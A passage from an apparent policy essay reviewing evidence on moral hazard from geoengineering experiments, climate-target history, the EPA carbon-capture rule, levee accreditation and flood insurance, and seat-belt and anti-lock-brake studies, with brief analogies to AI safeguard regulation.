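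The policymaker could also use geoengineering, which was free and either prevented the disaster completely or had no effect. A computer set the chance of success at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent and revealed it only to the policymaker. The citizens knew these five possibilities. Before deciding how much to give, they learned whether the policymaker had used geoengineering, but not whether it had worked.

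Citizens gave the same amount whether or not the policymaker used geoengineering, but policymakers seem to have expected them to give less if it was used. Ninety-nine per cent of policymakers used geoengineering when its chance of success was highest, but only 39 per cent did when it was lowest, even though it could do no direct harm. Andrews and colleagues call this expectation "moral hazard anticipation". They first reported it in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022), which concludes that it did damage although moral hazard itself did not.

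Even a moderately optimistic citizen could be tempted to give nothing. If the other three each give 40 tokens, a citizen who also gives 40 is sure of keeping 60. A citizen who gives nothing keeps 100 if geoengineering works and loses everything if it fails, which leaves more on average if the chance of success is above 60 per cent. The five possible chances of success average 50 per cent, but a citizen might reasonably guess that policymakers used geoengineering mainly when it was likely to work. The lack of any reaction is therefore quite strong evidence against personal moral hazard in this game.

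Slight distrust is enough to explain what the policymakers did. Suppose a policymaker thinks 80 per cent of groups would raise enough without geoengineering. If geoengineering has a 10 per cent chance of working, using it is a mistake if it would lower that share below about 78 per cent. If it has a 90 per cent chance, using it is right even if the citizens stop giving altogether.

In a second experiment, Andrews and colleagues didn't tell half the citizens the possible chances of success, so that they could imagine whatever chances they liked. Another group never heard of geoengineering. Citizens in every group gave about 50 tokens. Those who had heard of geoengineering gave slightly less than those who hadn't, but the researchers thought the difference was too small to mean much.

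These policymakers decided whether to use a technology, not how strict emission rules should be, and the citizens' payments were voluntary. The game therefore tests personal moral hazard but does not directly test political moral hazard. The policymakers were also ordinary online participants, unlike the officials Malhotra and colleagues surveyed. Any mistake these participants made was to withhold a useful technology, whereas political moral hazard means relying too much on a doubtful one. A direct test would let policymakers set a compulsory payment and check whether they lowered it when geoengineering became available.

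### When the technology is frightening

Real geoengineering could do harm, unlike the geoengineering in that game. *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 120 students played in groups of three for 15 rounds. In each round, players had 100 units of experimental money and chose how much to invest in preventing a disaster. For some students, geoengineering became available after the fifth round. These players made their investments, saw the results and then each chose a level of geoengineering. The highest level anyone chose applied to the whole group. Because players preferred different levels, and too much was costly, one player's choice could hurt the other two.

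Investment averaged about 48 units in the first five rounds, when everyone was playing the same game. In the last ten rounds, it averaged 41.0 units with geoengineering available and 32.6 without it. Investment fell over time in both versions, as it usually does in such games, but it fell less when geoengineering was available.

Players were probably protecting themselves from one another. Groups ended up with about 25 per cent more geoengineering than was best for them as a whole, usually because of the player who wanted the most. Investing more in prevention gave players less reason to use so much geoengineering.

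Fear of other players probably also explains the results of a second experiment, reported in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023). The 104 participants played in groups of four, and each group had 200 tokens in total. Each token a player put into a common fund protected 1 per cent of everyone's remaining tokens, so 100 tokens protected everything. If a group fell short, any member could deploy geoengineering for free, which would either save all the remaining tokens or destroy them all. Players knew the chance of success before they contributed.

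| Chance that geoengineering works | Average group contribution | Groups that reached 100 tokens | Players who chose to deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not available | 77.9 | 8% | – |
| 10% | 95.0 | 39% | 7% |
| 30% | 92.3 | 33% | 3% |
| 50% | 93.2 | 36% | 15% |
| 90% | 65.4 | 8% | 80% |

Groups contributed more when the technology was risky. At a 50 per cent chance of success, only 15 per cent of players chose to deploy it, but a single player's choice was enough. If four players decide independently, there is almost an even chance that at least one will choose deployment. Contributing enough to make geoengineering unnecessary was the only sure protection against a reckless partner.

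When geoengineering was 90 per cent likely to work, contributions fell by about 12 tokens, though this was not statistically significant. If the fall was real, it was probably justified. Without geoengineering, groups lost roughly 22 per cent of their remaining tokens on average. With a technology that fails one time in ten, they would lose 10 per cent on average, and once somebody has deployed it, the group's earlier contributions do not affect the result. Contributing less would have been a mistake if the players had believed the technology was 90 per cent likely to work when the true chance was 50 per cent, because they would then have lost half their remaining tokens on average.

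Many of the reassuring results in climate research may depend on people's dislike of geoengineering. Andrews and colleagues mention an earlier survey experiment in which people disliked it so much that they were willing to pay more for other measures to keep governments from using it. Few people are likely to feel that way about a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon. A promised AI safeguard, at least as its developer describes it, is more like the technology that was 90 per cent likely to work, which was the only case in which contributions fell. No one in these games could gain by exaggerating the odds.

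### Messages to the public

In 2019 Wagner and Merk wrote that crowding out was "clearly real", whatever one called it. *Presenting Balanced Geoengineering Information Has Little Effect on Mitigation Engagement* (2022) describes their later test of it on about 340,000 Facebook users. They measured whether messages about solar geoengineering or about removing carbon dioxide from the air changed people's willingness to support a large American environmental organisation. Compared with ordinary climate messages, these mostly had little effect in either direction. The exceptions involved extreme messengers or extreme ways of presenting the technology.

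The experiment had enough participants to detect small effects, and it measured what people did rather than what they said they would do. But a Facebook message is easy to ignore, and a message people barely notice can't make them complacent. Supporting an environmental charity is also different from supporting a law.

A later experiment, published by Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo in 2024 as *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, came closer to measuring support for binding rules. They gave some of their 2,284 American participants information about solar geoengineering, then measured donations to climate charities, clicks on petitions, plans to cut personal emissions and support for a carbon tax. They found no significant change in any of these, and their statistical tests suggested that any effect was too small to matter much.

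These experiments count against the part of Lin's argument that depends on a misled public. But they measured reactions to a single message, often a balanced one, about a technology that most people knew little about. Lin worried about years of campaigning by people who would leave out the drawbacks, and the Facebook results suggest that it can matter who delivers the message. None of the experiments measured what legislators do.

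### Climate targets and the technologies that came with them

The closest thing to evidence on governments is a history of international climate policy, *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (McLaren and Markusson, 2020). It divides that policy into five periods, each with different kinds of targets and different hopes for technology.

| Target | Main summits | Promised technologies | What had happened by 2020 |
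|---|---|---|---|
| Stable levels of greenhouse gases | Rio, 1992 | Nuclear power, bigger forests | Nuclear power had grown little for decades |
| Percentage cuts in emissions | Kyoto, 1997 | Cleaner fuels, energy efficiency, carbon capture | Cleaner fuels and efficiency fell short of what was promised, and capture was negligible |
| Limits on carbon dioxide in the air | Copenhagen, 2009 | Burning plants for energy and capturing the carbon | Negligible |
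| A fixed budget for total emissions | Durban, 2011, and Doha, 2012 | Carbon removal in general | Mostly unproven |
| Limits on temperature | Paris, 2015 | More carbon removal, perhaps solar geoengineering | Unproven |

They call these "technologies of prevarication". In their account, each one began as a cheaper way to meet a target. Governments then put off other measures, emissions kept rising, and the target could no longer be met without the technology.

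Much of this happened inside the computer models that governments use to plan climate policy. These models calculate the cheapest way to reach a target, and they give a future cost less weight than the same cost today. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it costs $100 to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide now and $200 to capture one in 30 years. If the model discounts future costs by 5 per cent a year, the later option counts as only about $46. Waiting is therefore the cheaper option in a model that treats future capture as certain. But if nobody builds the capture plants, the tonne stays in the air and it is too late to avoid it for $100.

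A promise could plausibly cause delay in this way without anyone lying. Lin feared that politicians would do something similar, except that here the reason for waiting comes from a technical forecast.

McLaren and Markusson give one fairly direct example of the effect of promised carbon capture. In the 2000s, companies justified new fossil-fuel power stations by calling them "capture-ready", meaning that carbon-capture equipment could be added later. McLaren and Markusson write that this helped construction continue. If regulators approved a plant that they would have refused without this label, the promise weakened a binding rule. But McLaren and Markusson don't identify such a plant or estimate how many there were.

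For the history as a whole, it is much harder to tell whether promises caused delay or merely coincided with it. The order of events fits both explanations. Emissions kept rising, which left less time to meet each target, so modellers had to assume more future carbon removal to show that the targets could still be met. To that extent, delay produced the promises. McLaren and Markusson accept that causes ran in both directions, which is why they speak of "co-evolution".

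Reluctance to cut emissions is also older than most of the promises. At the Rio summit in 1992, before carbon capture was prominent, President George H. W. Bush declared that the American way of life was not up for negotiation. Governments might have delayed just as long if nobody had suggested carbon capture, because cutting emissions was expensive and unpopular. McLaren and Markusson's own history includes other explanations, such as a preference for markets over regulation.

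Their British examples are also mixed. In 2008, when enthusiasm for carbon capture was high, Parliament legally required an 80 per cent cut in emissions by 2050. The next year the government said it would allow new coal power stations only if companies fitted capture equipment to part of the plant, and companies built none. Making the promised technology a condition for permission to pollute was stricter than the old rules.

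McLaren and Markusson nevertheless make the causal claim that each promise "has enabled a continued politics of prevarication" by raising hopes of better options later. Lancaster University's *Why relying on new technology won’t save the planet*, which announced the research, states that technological promises have delayed climate action. McLaren (2020), *A brief history of climate targets and technological promises*, makes the same claim with little qualification. But according to Ensia, an environmental magazine, McLaren and Markusson end their paper by encouraging researchers to examine the "potential relationship" between promises and delay.

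The evidence supports that more cautious wording. Researchers have found a repeated pattern and a believable mechanism, but they have not compared what governments did with what they would have done without the promises. A stronger test would compare similar countries that relied on carbon capture to different extents, or search official records for decisions that ministers justified by pointing to future technology. Without such a comparison, nobody can calculate an offset share, the part of a technology's benefit lost through the reaction to it.

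### A stricter rule based on carbon capture

American law can turn a promising technology into a reason for more regulation. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) bases its limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction" that it considers "adequately demonstrated". If a better technology becomes available, the agency can set a stricter limit. Companies may meet the limit in any way they like.

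In April 2024 the Biden administration's EPA issued a rule that set limits based on 90 per cent carbon capture for new gas plants that ran for much of the year and coal plants due to operate in 2039 or later. Those limits would apply from 2032. Coal plants closing from 2032 to 2038 would face a milder limit from 2030, based on replacing 40 per cent of their coal with gas, and those closing earlier would be exempt. The EPA left existing gas plants for a later rule.

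Without carbon capture, the EPA would have had to set much weaker limits for coal plants whose owners planned to keep them open. In 2022 the Supreme Court had ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* that the agency could not base limits on a general shift from coal to cleaner sources of electricity. The main alternatives to carbon capture were burning some gas in coal plants and making the plants slightly more efficient.

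The EPA's opponents argued that nobody had adequately demonstrated 90 per cent capture. The agency relied partly on Boundary Dam, a Canadian coal plant that began capturing carbon in 2014, and on the Petra Nova project in Texas. Critics replied that breakdowns had often kept Boundary Dam well below its planned rate. Petra Nova treated only part of the exhaust from one generating unit, and it had received federal money. Critics also doubted that companies could build enough pipelines and storage sites by 2032.

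The EPA answered that engineers understood the breakdowns and could prevent them, and that Petra Nova had captured about 90 per cent of the carbon dioxide in the exhaust it treated. It also argued that the law allowed it to consider what the industry could achieve by the deadline. Earlier court decisions partly supported this argument, since they did not require a technology to be in routine use before the agency relied on it.

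The two sides were partly answering different questions. The equipment had worked at a few sites, so it was more than a promise, but no country had used it across its whole fleet of power stations. Whether that counts as "adequately demonstrated" depends on how far ahead a regulator may look. A regulator who waits until a technology is common may never give companies a reason to adopt it widely, but one who acts too early may demand something that companies can't deliver.

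The courts didn't settle the matter. A federal appeals court refused to suspend the rule in July 2024, and the Supreme Court also refused in October. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the challengers would probably succeed on at least some of their claims, but did not need emergency help because compliance work would not begin until June 2025. That month the EPA, now under President Trump, proposed to repeal all its greenhouse gas limits for power plants. As an alternative, it proposed to repeal only some of them, including those based on carbon capture, arguing that 90 per cent capture had not been adequately demonstrated.

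The rule had not yet required any coal plant to capture carbon. It is still a clear exception to the pattern McLaren and Markusson describe, because officials used an immature technology to justify a tougher legal duty. They could do so because Congress had tied the strictness of the limit to the best available technology. A law that required AI developers to match the best demonstrated safeguards would work similarly, and each advance in safety would be an argument for tightening it. But the carbon rule's opponents could also attack its technical basis, much as industry groups in California argued that auditors were not ready for compulsory audits.

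### Persuaded citizens or vested interests

Even if citizens hardly react to news of geoengineering, people who never wanted to cut emissions may still use promised technologies to cause delay. Wagner and Merk, for example, expected fossil-fuel interests to use geoengineering as an excuse. A company needs only to give legislators a respectable reason to wait, even if the public doubts that the technology will work.

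Lin notes that utilities, oil companies and other heavy polluters would save money if governments relied on geoengineering instead of emission cuts. One early example Lin describes is a geoengineering project at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation that had financed attacks on climate science. One of the project's directors, Lee Lane, told a committee of Congress that methods such as stratospheric particles were "very likely" to be feasible and effective. But the other director, Samuel Thernstrom, later said that geoengineering should complement emission cuts, not replace them, so even within one organisation, supporters of the technology didn't all use it to argue for delay.

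Carbon capture in the United States gives this explanation more support. In 2008, coal and power companies paid for advertisements about "clean coal", a term that relied partly on future carbon capture. In 2024, when the EPA based a legal requirement on carbon capture, the main association of investor-owned power companies said the technology was not ready for full-scale use. These positions are compatible, since a technology can be promising without being ready by the rule's 2032 deadline. But companies have an obvious interest in sounding optimistic about carbon capture when that helps delay regulation and doubtful when a regulation depends on it.

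We can't tell from motive alone how much delay the promise adds. Suppose fossil-fuel companies could block 70 of 100 climate bills without mentioning carbon capture, and 75 if they mentioned it. The promise would then be responsible for only 5 of the 75 blocked bills, although lobbyists might mention it in all of them. It could make more difference in a legislature with many undecided members. No study discussed here measures this effect, and the games had no player who profited from the disaster and could lobby the policymaker.

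Vested interests also can't explain all of the delay. McLaren notes that oil companies have invested enthusiastically in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, but that promises can cause delay without anyone intending it. The modellers who included future carbon capture were trying to find affordable ways to meet ambitious targets, and ministers who followed their results may have thought they were being responsible. Including the chance that carbon capture would fail in the models might have corrected this mistake, but exposing lobbyists would not have.

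Several experiments have tested whether promised climate technologies weaken public support for cutting emissions, and they found little effect. The evidence that vested interests use these promises to delay policy is weaker. Lobbying is still the more plausible cause of delay, because lobbyists have a strong reason to use the argument and need to convince far fewer people. If lobbying is the main cause, better public information about a technology's limits would help less than a rule that makes companies pay for delaying.

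Lin suggested that countries could agree not to deploy geoengineering until they had made specified emission cuts, or promise to spend $20 on adapting to climate change for every dollar they spent on developing geoengineering. He wanted countries to start acting on these commitments at the outset, in ways others could check, because a government tempted to relax its climate efforts would also be tempted to break its promises.

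## Levees, flood insurance and building on protected land

In the United States, federal rules require many owners of flood-prone property to buy flood insurance, and they limit how people may build there. Both requirements lapse when the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) accredits a levee that protects the land. The regulations make this connection between the levee and the relaxed rules explicit, whereas in the AI and climate cases it was often unclear whether officials had relaxed a rule because of a technology. Researchers have also measured some of the private reaction to levees.

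### The levee exemption

Congress set up the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968. Its maps mark land with at least a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year as a Special Flood Hazard Area. According to FEMA's *Reduce Your Risk*, communities must enforce the programme's building rules in this area, and most people with mortgages there must buy flood insurance. The main building rule is that the lowest floor of a new house must be at or above the level a 1 per cent flood would reach.

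When FEMA accredits a levee, it moves the land behind the levee to a moderate-hazard zone. Builders can put new houses there at ground level unless the state or town has a stricter rule. Owners can go without flood insurance, though FEMA's *Be an Informed Resource* warns that a lender may still require it and that the hazard is "just reduced, not removed".

The levee standard described in the National Research Council's *Levees and the National Flood Insurance Program* (2013) dates from 1985. A levee must hold back a flood that has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any year, with height to spare, usually three feet on a river. It must meet engineering standards, a public body must oversee its upkeep, and a professional engineer must certify the data.

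People often call a 1 per cent flood a "100-year flood", which makes it sound remote. But the chance of at least one larger flood during a 30-year mortgage is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26, or 26 per cent.

This assumes that the risk stays the same and that one year's flooding doesn't affect the next. A levee that could hold back a 0.2 per cent flood, the "500-year" standard, would cut the figure to about 6 per cent. A levee's spare height lowers the chance of flooding, but poor maintenance raises it.

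### Why officials kept a weak standard

The exemption began informally in the early 1970s. Mapmakers found levees that had withstood large floods, and communities asked them to exclude the land behind these levees from the hazard area. After congressional hearings in 1973, the federal insurance office agreed, apparently without writing a formal rule. Often nobody inspected the levees, and officials accepted them mainly because the federal government had built them or they had survived a big flood.

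Government experts soon objected. In 1980 the head of the insurance office recommended that FEMA consider a higher standard, noting that overtopped or broken levees played a part in about a third of flood disasters. A 100-year levee also protected people less well than raising each house to the same flood level, because a raised house takes in only the water above that level, while an overtopped levee can let low ground flood much more deeply. FEMA also worried that communities were building levees to exactly the 100-year level just so their land would no longer be classed as a hazard area.

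In 1982 a committee of the National Research Council proposed requiring people on low ground to buy flood insurance unless their levee could hold back a 500-year flood. FEMA's 1985 regulations did not include this requirement. After the Mississippi flooded in 1993, a White House committee made a similar proposal, but neither Congress nor the administration acted on it.

This case is closer to political moral hazard than anything in the AI or climate cases. Levees do reduce flooding, so some relaxation, such as lower premiums, was warranted. But officials removed the whole duty once levees met a standard that their own engineers thought too low for cities. Experts warned them so often that they can't have had much of a false sense of security. Local pressure is a better explanation. When levees in West Monroe, Louisiana, were accredited, the mayor told Insurance Journal (2014) that it would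 save people a lot of money and was "a great comfort".

The all-or-nothing standard can also be too harsh. For many years, FEMA's maps treated a levee that fell just short of accreditation as if it did not exist. Stanford Woods Institute's *Levee accreditation and its links to insurance costs in California* reports that from 2009 to 2020, households behind such levees paid about twice the premiums they would have paid if the levees had been accredited. FEMA has since changed its pricing, but accreditation still affects who must buy insurance and how they may build.

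### Burby's two paradoxes

When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in August 2005, the levees failed, much of the city flooded, and more than 1,700 people died across the region. In *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, Burby (2006) attributes the scale of the losses to two paradoxes.

The "safe development paradox" is the idea that when the federal government tries to make hazardous places safer, it increases the potential for catastrophic damage, because protection encourages people to build there. The Army Corps of Engineers planned for such building when it justified its hurricane levees around Lake Pontchartrain in New Orleans. Nearly 80 per cent of the benefits it counted came from new development that the levees would make possible, and only about a fifth came from protecting existing buildings.

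Burby's "local government paradox" is that local officials do too little to limit their communities' vulnerability, even though their own residents suffer most of the harm. Their incentives help explain this. New houses bring in tax revenue for the town straight away, while the federal government pays for much of the levee and much of the relief after a disaster. A mayor who allows building on low ground may also have left office before the flood comes.

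Katrina is an imperfect test of the first paradox because several of the floodwalls broke before the water reached the top. Better engineering would have prevented much of the flooding, no matter how many people lived behind the walls. But the engineering failure destroyed far more homes than it would have if less had been built there.

Local officials don't always neglect the hazard. *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* argues that good local planning can reduce losses. According to ASFPM's *The US Is Finally Curbing Floodplain Development, Research Shows*, a later study found that developers had built 844,000 homes on American floodplains since about 2000, fewer than the appeal of waterside land would suggest. The Daily Climate's *Cities across the US are reducing risky floodplain development* credits local measures such as zoning and lists Louisiana and Florida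 as exceptions. But a count based on FEMA's hazard areas would miss homes built behind accredited levees, because that land is no longer in a hazard area.

### Building on protected land

*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* provides the best national evidence on building. It combines the government's levee database with about 70 years of land-use maps, and finds that once levees were in place, towns expanded faster on protected floodplains than in the surrounding areas. The pace of expansion rose by 62 per cent on the floodplain, compared with 29 per cent in the county as a whole. The paper interprets the difference as a change in how people see the risk.

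The difference could also arise because governments build levees where they already expect growth. People might move in because the land is safer, without misjudging the remaining risk.

The effect later weakened and then reversed, which the researchers associate with regulation. Accreditation removes the federal building rules behind a levee, but only about 17 per cent of levees in the national database are accredited, and the rules still applied behind many of the others. If regulation did cause the reversal, the exemption removes the rules that limited building.

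Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, studied levees built under the Flood Control Act of 1936. House prices rose on protected land compared with land just outside it. The estimated change in population density was positive or negative depending on the method, so the evidence that people valued the protection is stronger than the evidence that more people moved in.

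They also modelled what happens when people expect the government to protect them later. If enough people build on a floodplain, the government will find it worthwhile to build or maintain a levee for them, and people who foresee this have a reason to build there. In the model, a government that can't commit to a long-term plan builds a much larger levee system and draws three to four times as many people into the floodplain as one that can. These people are responding to protection that doesn't yet exist, much as a developer might release a risky AI system because it expects a better safeguard to arrive in time.

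### Who gave up insurance

A new levee reduces flooding immediately, but the price of flood insurance and the duty to buy it stay the same until FEMA accredits the levee, often several years later. Vinnakota (2024), in *Essays in the Economics of Natural Disasters*, used this delay to separate people who chose to go without insurance from those whom the law no longer required to have it. She compared towns that had just gained a levee with towns that would gain one later.

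Across 165 levees, the share of homes with flood insurance fell by 1.6 percentage points after construction, from 8 per cent. The effects of construction and accreditation were estimated separately for 40 levees with known dates for both.

| Stage | Duty to insure in the hazard area | Estimated share of homes insured |
|---|---|---|
| Before the levee | Yes | 5.1% |
| Levee built, not yet accredited | Yes | 1.9% |
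| Levee accredited | No | 4.3% |

Most of the people who gave up insurance did so without any change in the law. Some had never been required to buy it, and others probably ignored the requirement. Enforcement is weak. Vinnakota cites an estimate that only 48 per cent of households on 100-year floodplains had a policy in 2019. Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and colleagues (2024) also find widespread underinsurance inside and outside the hazard areas.

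After accreditation ended the duty to buy flood insurance, coverage rose by 2.4 percentage points, probably because the average premium fell by about $100, or roughly a tenth. Because the price and the duty changed together, these figures don't show how many people stopped buying because they were free to. For example, the end of the duty could have lowered coverage by 1 point while cheaper premiums raised it by 3.4.

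These estimates are imprecise because they cover only 40 levees, and neither is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. *Levees* (Vinnakota and Ziff, 2023), an earlier version of the study, put the recovery after accreditation at 1.7 points, which could have been chance. The data also cover whole towns, including homes that the levee doesn't protect. Still, the results suggest that private choice reduced insurance more than the legal exemption did.

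The same may not be true of building. None of these studies separates developers who would have built at ground level anyway from those who did so because the elevation rule had lapsed. Building also affects total damage more than insurance does. A family that cancels its policy changes only who pays for the damage, while a new house at ground level adds to it.

### When the remaining risk is worth taking

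More building behind a levee isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 houses stand on land with a 5 per cent yearly chance of a flood that would do $100,000 of damage to each. Expected damage is $500,000 a year. A levee that cuts the chance to 1 per cent reduces this to $100,000. If developers then build another 100 houses, expected damage rises to $200,000, which offsets 25 per cent of the levee's benefit. Developers would have to add 400 houses in total to cancel the benefit.

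However, a flood that gets past the levee now does $20 million of damage instead of $10 million. This is a small example of Burby's paradox, and the levee can still make people safer on average. If a new house has expected flood damage of $1,000 a year, it is worth building if living there is worth at least $1,000 a year more than living on the next best site. When somebody else pays part of the damage, people may build houses that don't meet this test. Fabian, an economist at Brown University, found that new development declined when the flood programme tied premiums more closely to risk, which suggests that cheap insurance had encouraged some building. But Gruber and Solomon (2026), in *Optimal Flood Insurance in a Second-Best World*, calculate that the benefits of subsidising flood insurance clearly outweigh the costs of moral hazard.

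Many accredited levees also exceed the minimum. Among those with data in Vinnakota and Ziff's sample, the average yearly chance of a flood beyond the levee's capacity was 0.24 per cent, or about 7 per cent over 30 years.

Vinnakota estimates that a mile of levee prevents $4.5 million of damage a year and reduces spending on insurance by about $183,000. The damage figure seems high, because it implies more than $5,000 of avoided damage per house every year, or over $150,000 in 30 years. For the insurance figure, Vinnakota appears to treat a 20 per cent fall in coverage as a fall of 20 percentage points, although only 8 per cent of homes had insurance to begin with. With the measured fall of 1.6 points, the same calculation gives about $19,000. On either figure, the lost insurance is small compared with the avoided damage.

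A levee can reduce average damage and still leave some people worse off. UC Davis reports that the Sny levee system, on the Mississippi in Illinois, prevents about $51 million of damage a year, mainly to farms. But up to a third of the homes behind it face a higher risk of damage than they would with no levee, because a breach is so destructive. It is hard to defend exempting those households from flood insurance.

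### Credit for unfinished levees

Levees have a known design standard, and engineers can measure a levee's height, test the soil beneath it and compare the results with river records. A promised AI technique is not yet finished, so regulators can't inspect it, and there is no agreed standard for it to meet. Officials who relaxed a rule because of such a technique would have much less evidence to support their decision.

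Officials have sometimes given credit even to levees that were unfinished or not yet shown to meet the standard. In 1974 Congress allowed this for certain unfinished structures. Today FEMA has a separate zone for land behind levees on which work is progressing adequately, but this zone is still part of the hazard area, where insurance is compulsory. Provisional accreditation goes further. According to IEMA, the Illinois emergency agency, it removes the duty to buy insurance while the levee's owner is still gathering evidence that the levee meets the standard. New Orleans gained accreditation in 2014 after $11.8 billion of improvements, Insurance Journal reported, although the Corps had not yet installed protection against erosion.

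Land behind some levees that fail the standard can now be exempt too. Since 2013, FEMA has been able to put this land in Zone D, which means the agency hasn't determined the flood risk. Federal rules require neither insurance nor minimum building standards in Zone D, so FEMA (2020) says the label "can be misleading".

FEMA can withdraw a levee's accreditation, and a similar power would be useful for AI. A week before Katrina, the agency told its mapmakers to check existing levees against the 1985 standard and to restore the insurance and building requirements wherever an owner couldn't show that a levee met it. Restoring them is unpopular. In one community about to lose its exemption, residents faced new insurance bills and tight limits on building, and a critic asked Insurance Journal (2019) readers to imagine selling a house whose flood insurance cost as much as its mortgage. People who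 buy or build under an exemption have a reason to defend it, even after engineers have found that the levee is too weak.

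## Seat belts, air bags and driver assistance

A driver who feels safer can speed up the same day, while the land behind a levee takes years to fill with houses. Roads also provide a test of personal moral hazard. Seat belts protect people inside a car but not pedestrians or cyclists, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should rise.

### Peltzman's claim and his critics

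In the mid to late 1960s the US government required several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", as quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023).

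Engineering studies had implied that road deaths would be about 20 per cent higher without the new equipment. Peltzman used figures from before the rules to estimate how the death rate depended on income, speed, drinking, the number of young drivers and other factors. He then projected what the rate would have been without regulation and found that the actual rate was about the same. Fewer car occupants seemed to be dying, but more pedestrians were, and there were more non-fatal accidents. He argued that drivers take more risks in safer cars because an accident would harm them less.

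If the equipment should have prevented a sixth of deaths but prevented none, the offset share is 100 per cent. This figure includes more than careless driving, because Peltzman also allowed for the safety that buyers would have demanded without a law. A law that gives people belts they would have bought anyway saves few lives, regardless of how they drive. The abstract of Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) claims only that the evidence is "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

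Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among people in the regulated cars. Peltzman had used national trends, which mix new cars with old ones that lacked the safety equipment. Critics also reported errors in his data and found that his model predicted death rates badly even for the years before regulation. This seriously weakens his conclusion, which depends on comparing actual deaths with the model's predictions.

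Robertson later compared the vehicles themselves. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978, and estimated that the federal standards had prevented some 37,000 deaths. The regulated cars were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman's theory predicts. Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* and found little or no offset.

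### What happened when states required seat belts

New York's seat-belt law took effect in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire followed over the next eleven years. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used the different starting dates to study the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. It also used data on how many people wore belts, mostly from observers counting at junctions.

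Cohen and Einav found that seat belt use clearly reduced deaths among car occupants and had no significant effect on deaths among other people. They looked only at changes in belt use that came from seat belt laws, because people are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous. Without that restriction, states where more people wore belts had more deaths, both inside and outside cars, which could be mistaken for evidence for Peltzman.

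Their main estimate still allows for some offset. Each extra percentage point of belt use lowered occupant deaths per mile driven by 52 units, on an arbitrary scale, and raised deaths outside cars by 7. If both numbers were exact, these extra deaths would cancel about 13 per cent of the lives saved. But the margin of error on the second number runs from a small fall in deaths outside cars to a rise of about 21 units, or 40 per cent of the benefit.

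This calculation leaves out deaths among belted drivers and their passengers that occur because belted drivers crash more often. Comparing it with official forecasts gives a rough upper limit on the effect of careless driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) expected 5,536 fewer deaths a year if belt use rose from 68 to 90 per cent, while Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. If careless driving explained the whole gap, it would have cancelled between 46 and 73 per cent of the benefit. Cohen and Einav instead attribute the gap to NHTSA's method, which inferred belt use from people in fatal crashes rather than from ordinary traffic.

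When Newfoundland began enforcing a seat belt law, the share of people wearing belts rose from 16 to 77 per cent. Researchers measured drivers' speeds, following distances and behaviour at junctions before and after, and compared the results with those from Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Newfoundland's drivers became no more reckless, and they slowed down on expressways.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia repeated the American analysis in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022), adding data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 per cent. Weaker laws, under which police need another reason to stop the car, had smaller effects that depended on the statistical method. In most versions of the analysis, neither kind of law affected deaths outside cars. But three of four estimates weighted by state population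 showed more deaths outside cars after a state moved from the weaker kind of law to the stronger one.

### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can still steer while braking hard. Unlike seat belts, they can make a car feel more capable, so they are more likely to change how people drive.

Researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with and without anti-lock brakes, collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and studied how the drivers behaved in 1985 and 1986. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes the study as a test of risk homeostasis, the theory that people adjust their behaviour until their risk returns to a level they accept. Crash rates in the two groups were much the same, although the types of crash differed. An earlier analysis had predicted that anti-lock brakes on every German car would prevent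 10 to 15 per cent of severe crashes. If the brakes should have helped the taxis that much, about 100 per cent of the expected benefit was offset.

This study has the least confounded design in the field because drivers were randomly assigned to cars, so cautious drivers couldn't choose the safer one. The researchers identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do in some conditions. But taxi drivers drive all day and can earn more by hurrying, so they have more opportunity than most people to learn what better brakes allow, and more reason to use it. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), a study of 213 taxis in Oslo, found that drivers with anti-lock brakes left shorter gaps to the car in front but drove no faster.

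Ordinary American drivers also gained less from anti-lock brakes than engineers had expected. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, cite an analysis in which fatal crashes between vehicles on wet roads fell by 24 per cent, but fatal crashes where a single car ran off the road rose by 28 per cent. On a test track, people who had practised hard braking with anti-lock brakes drove faster than people with ordinary brakes.

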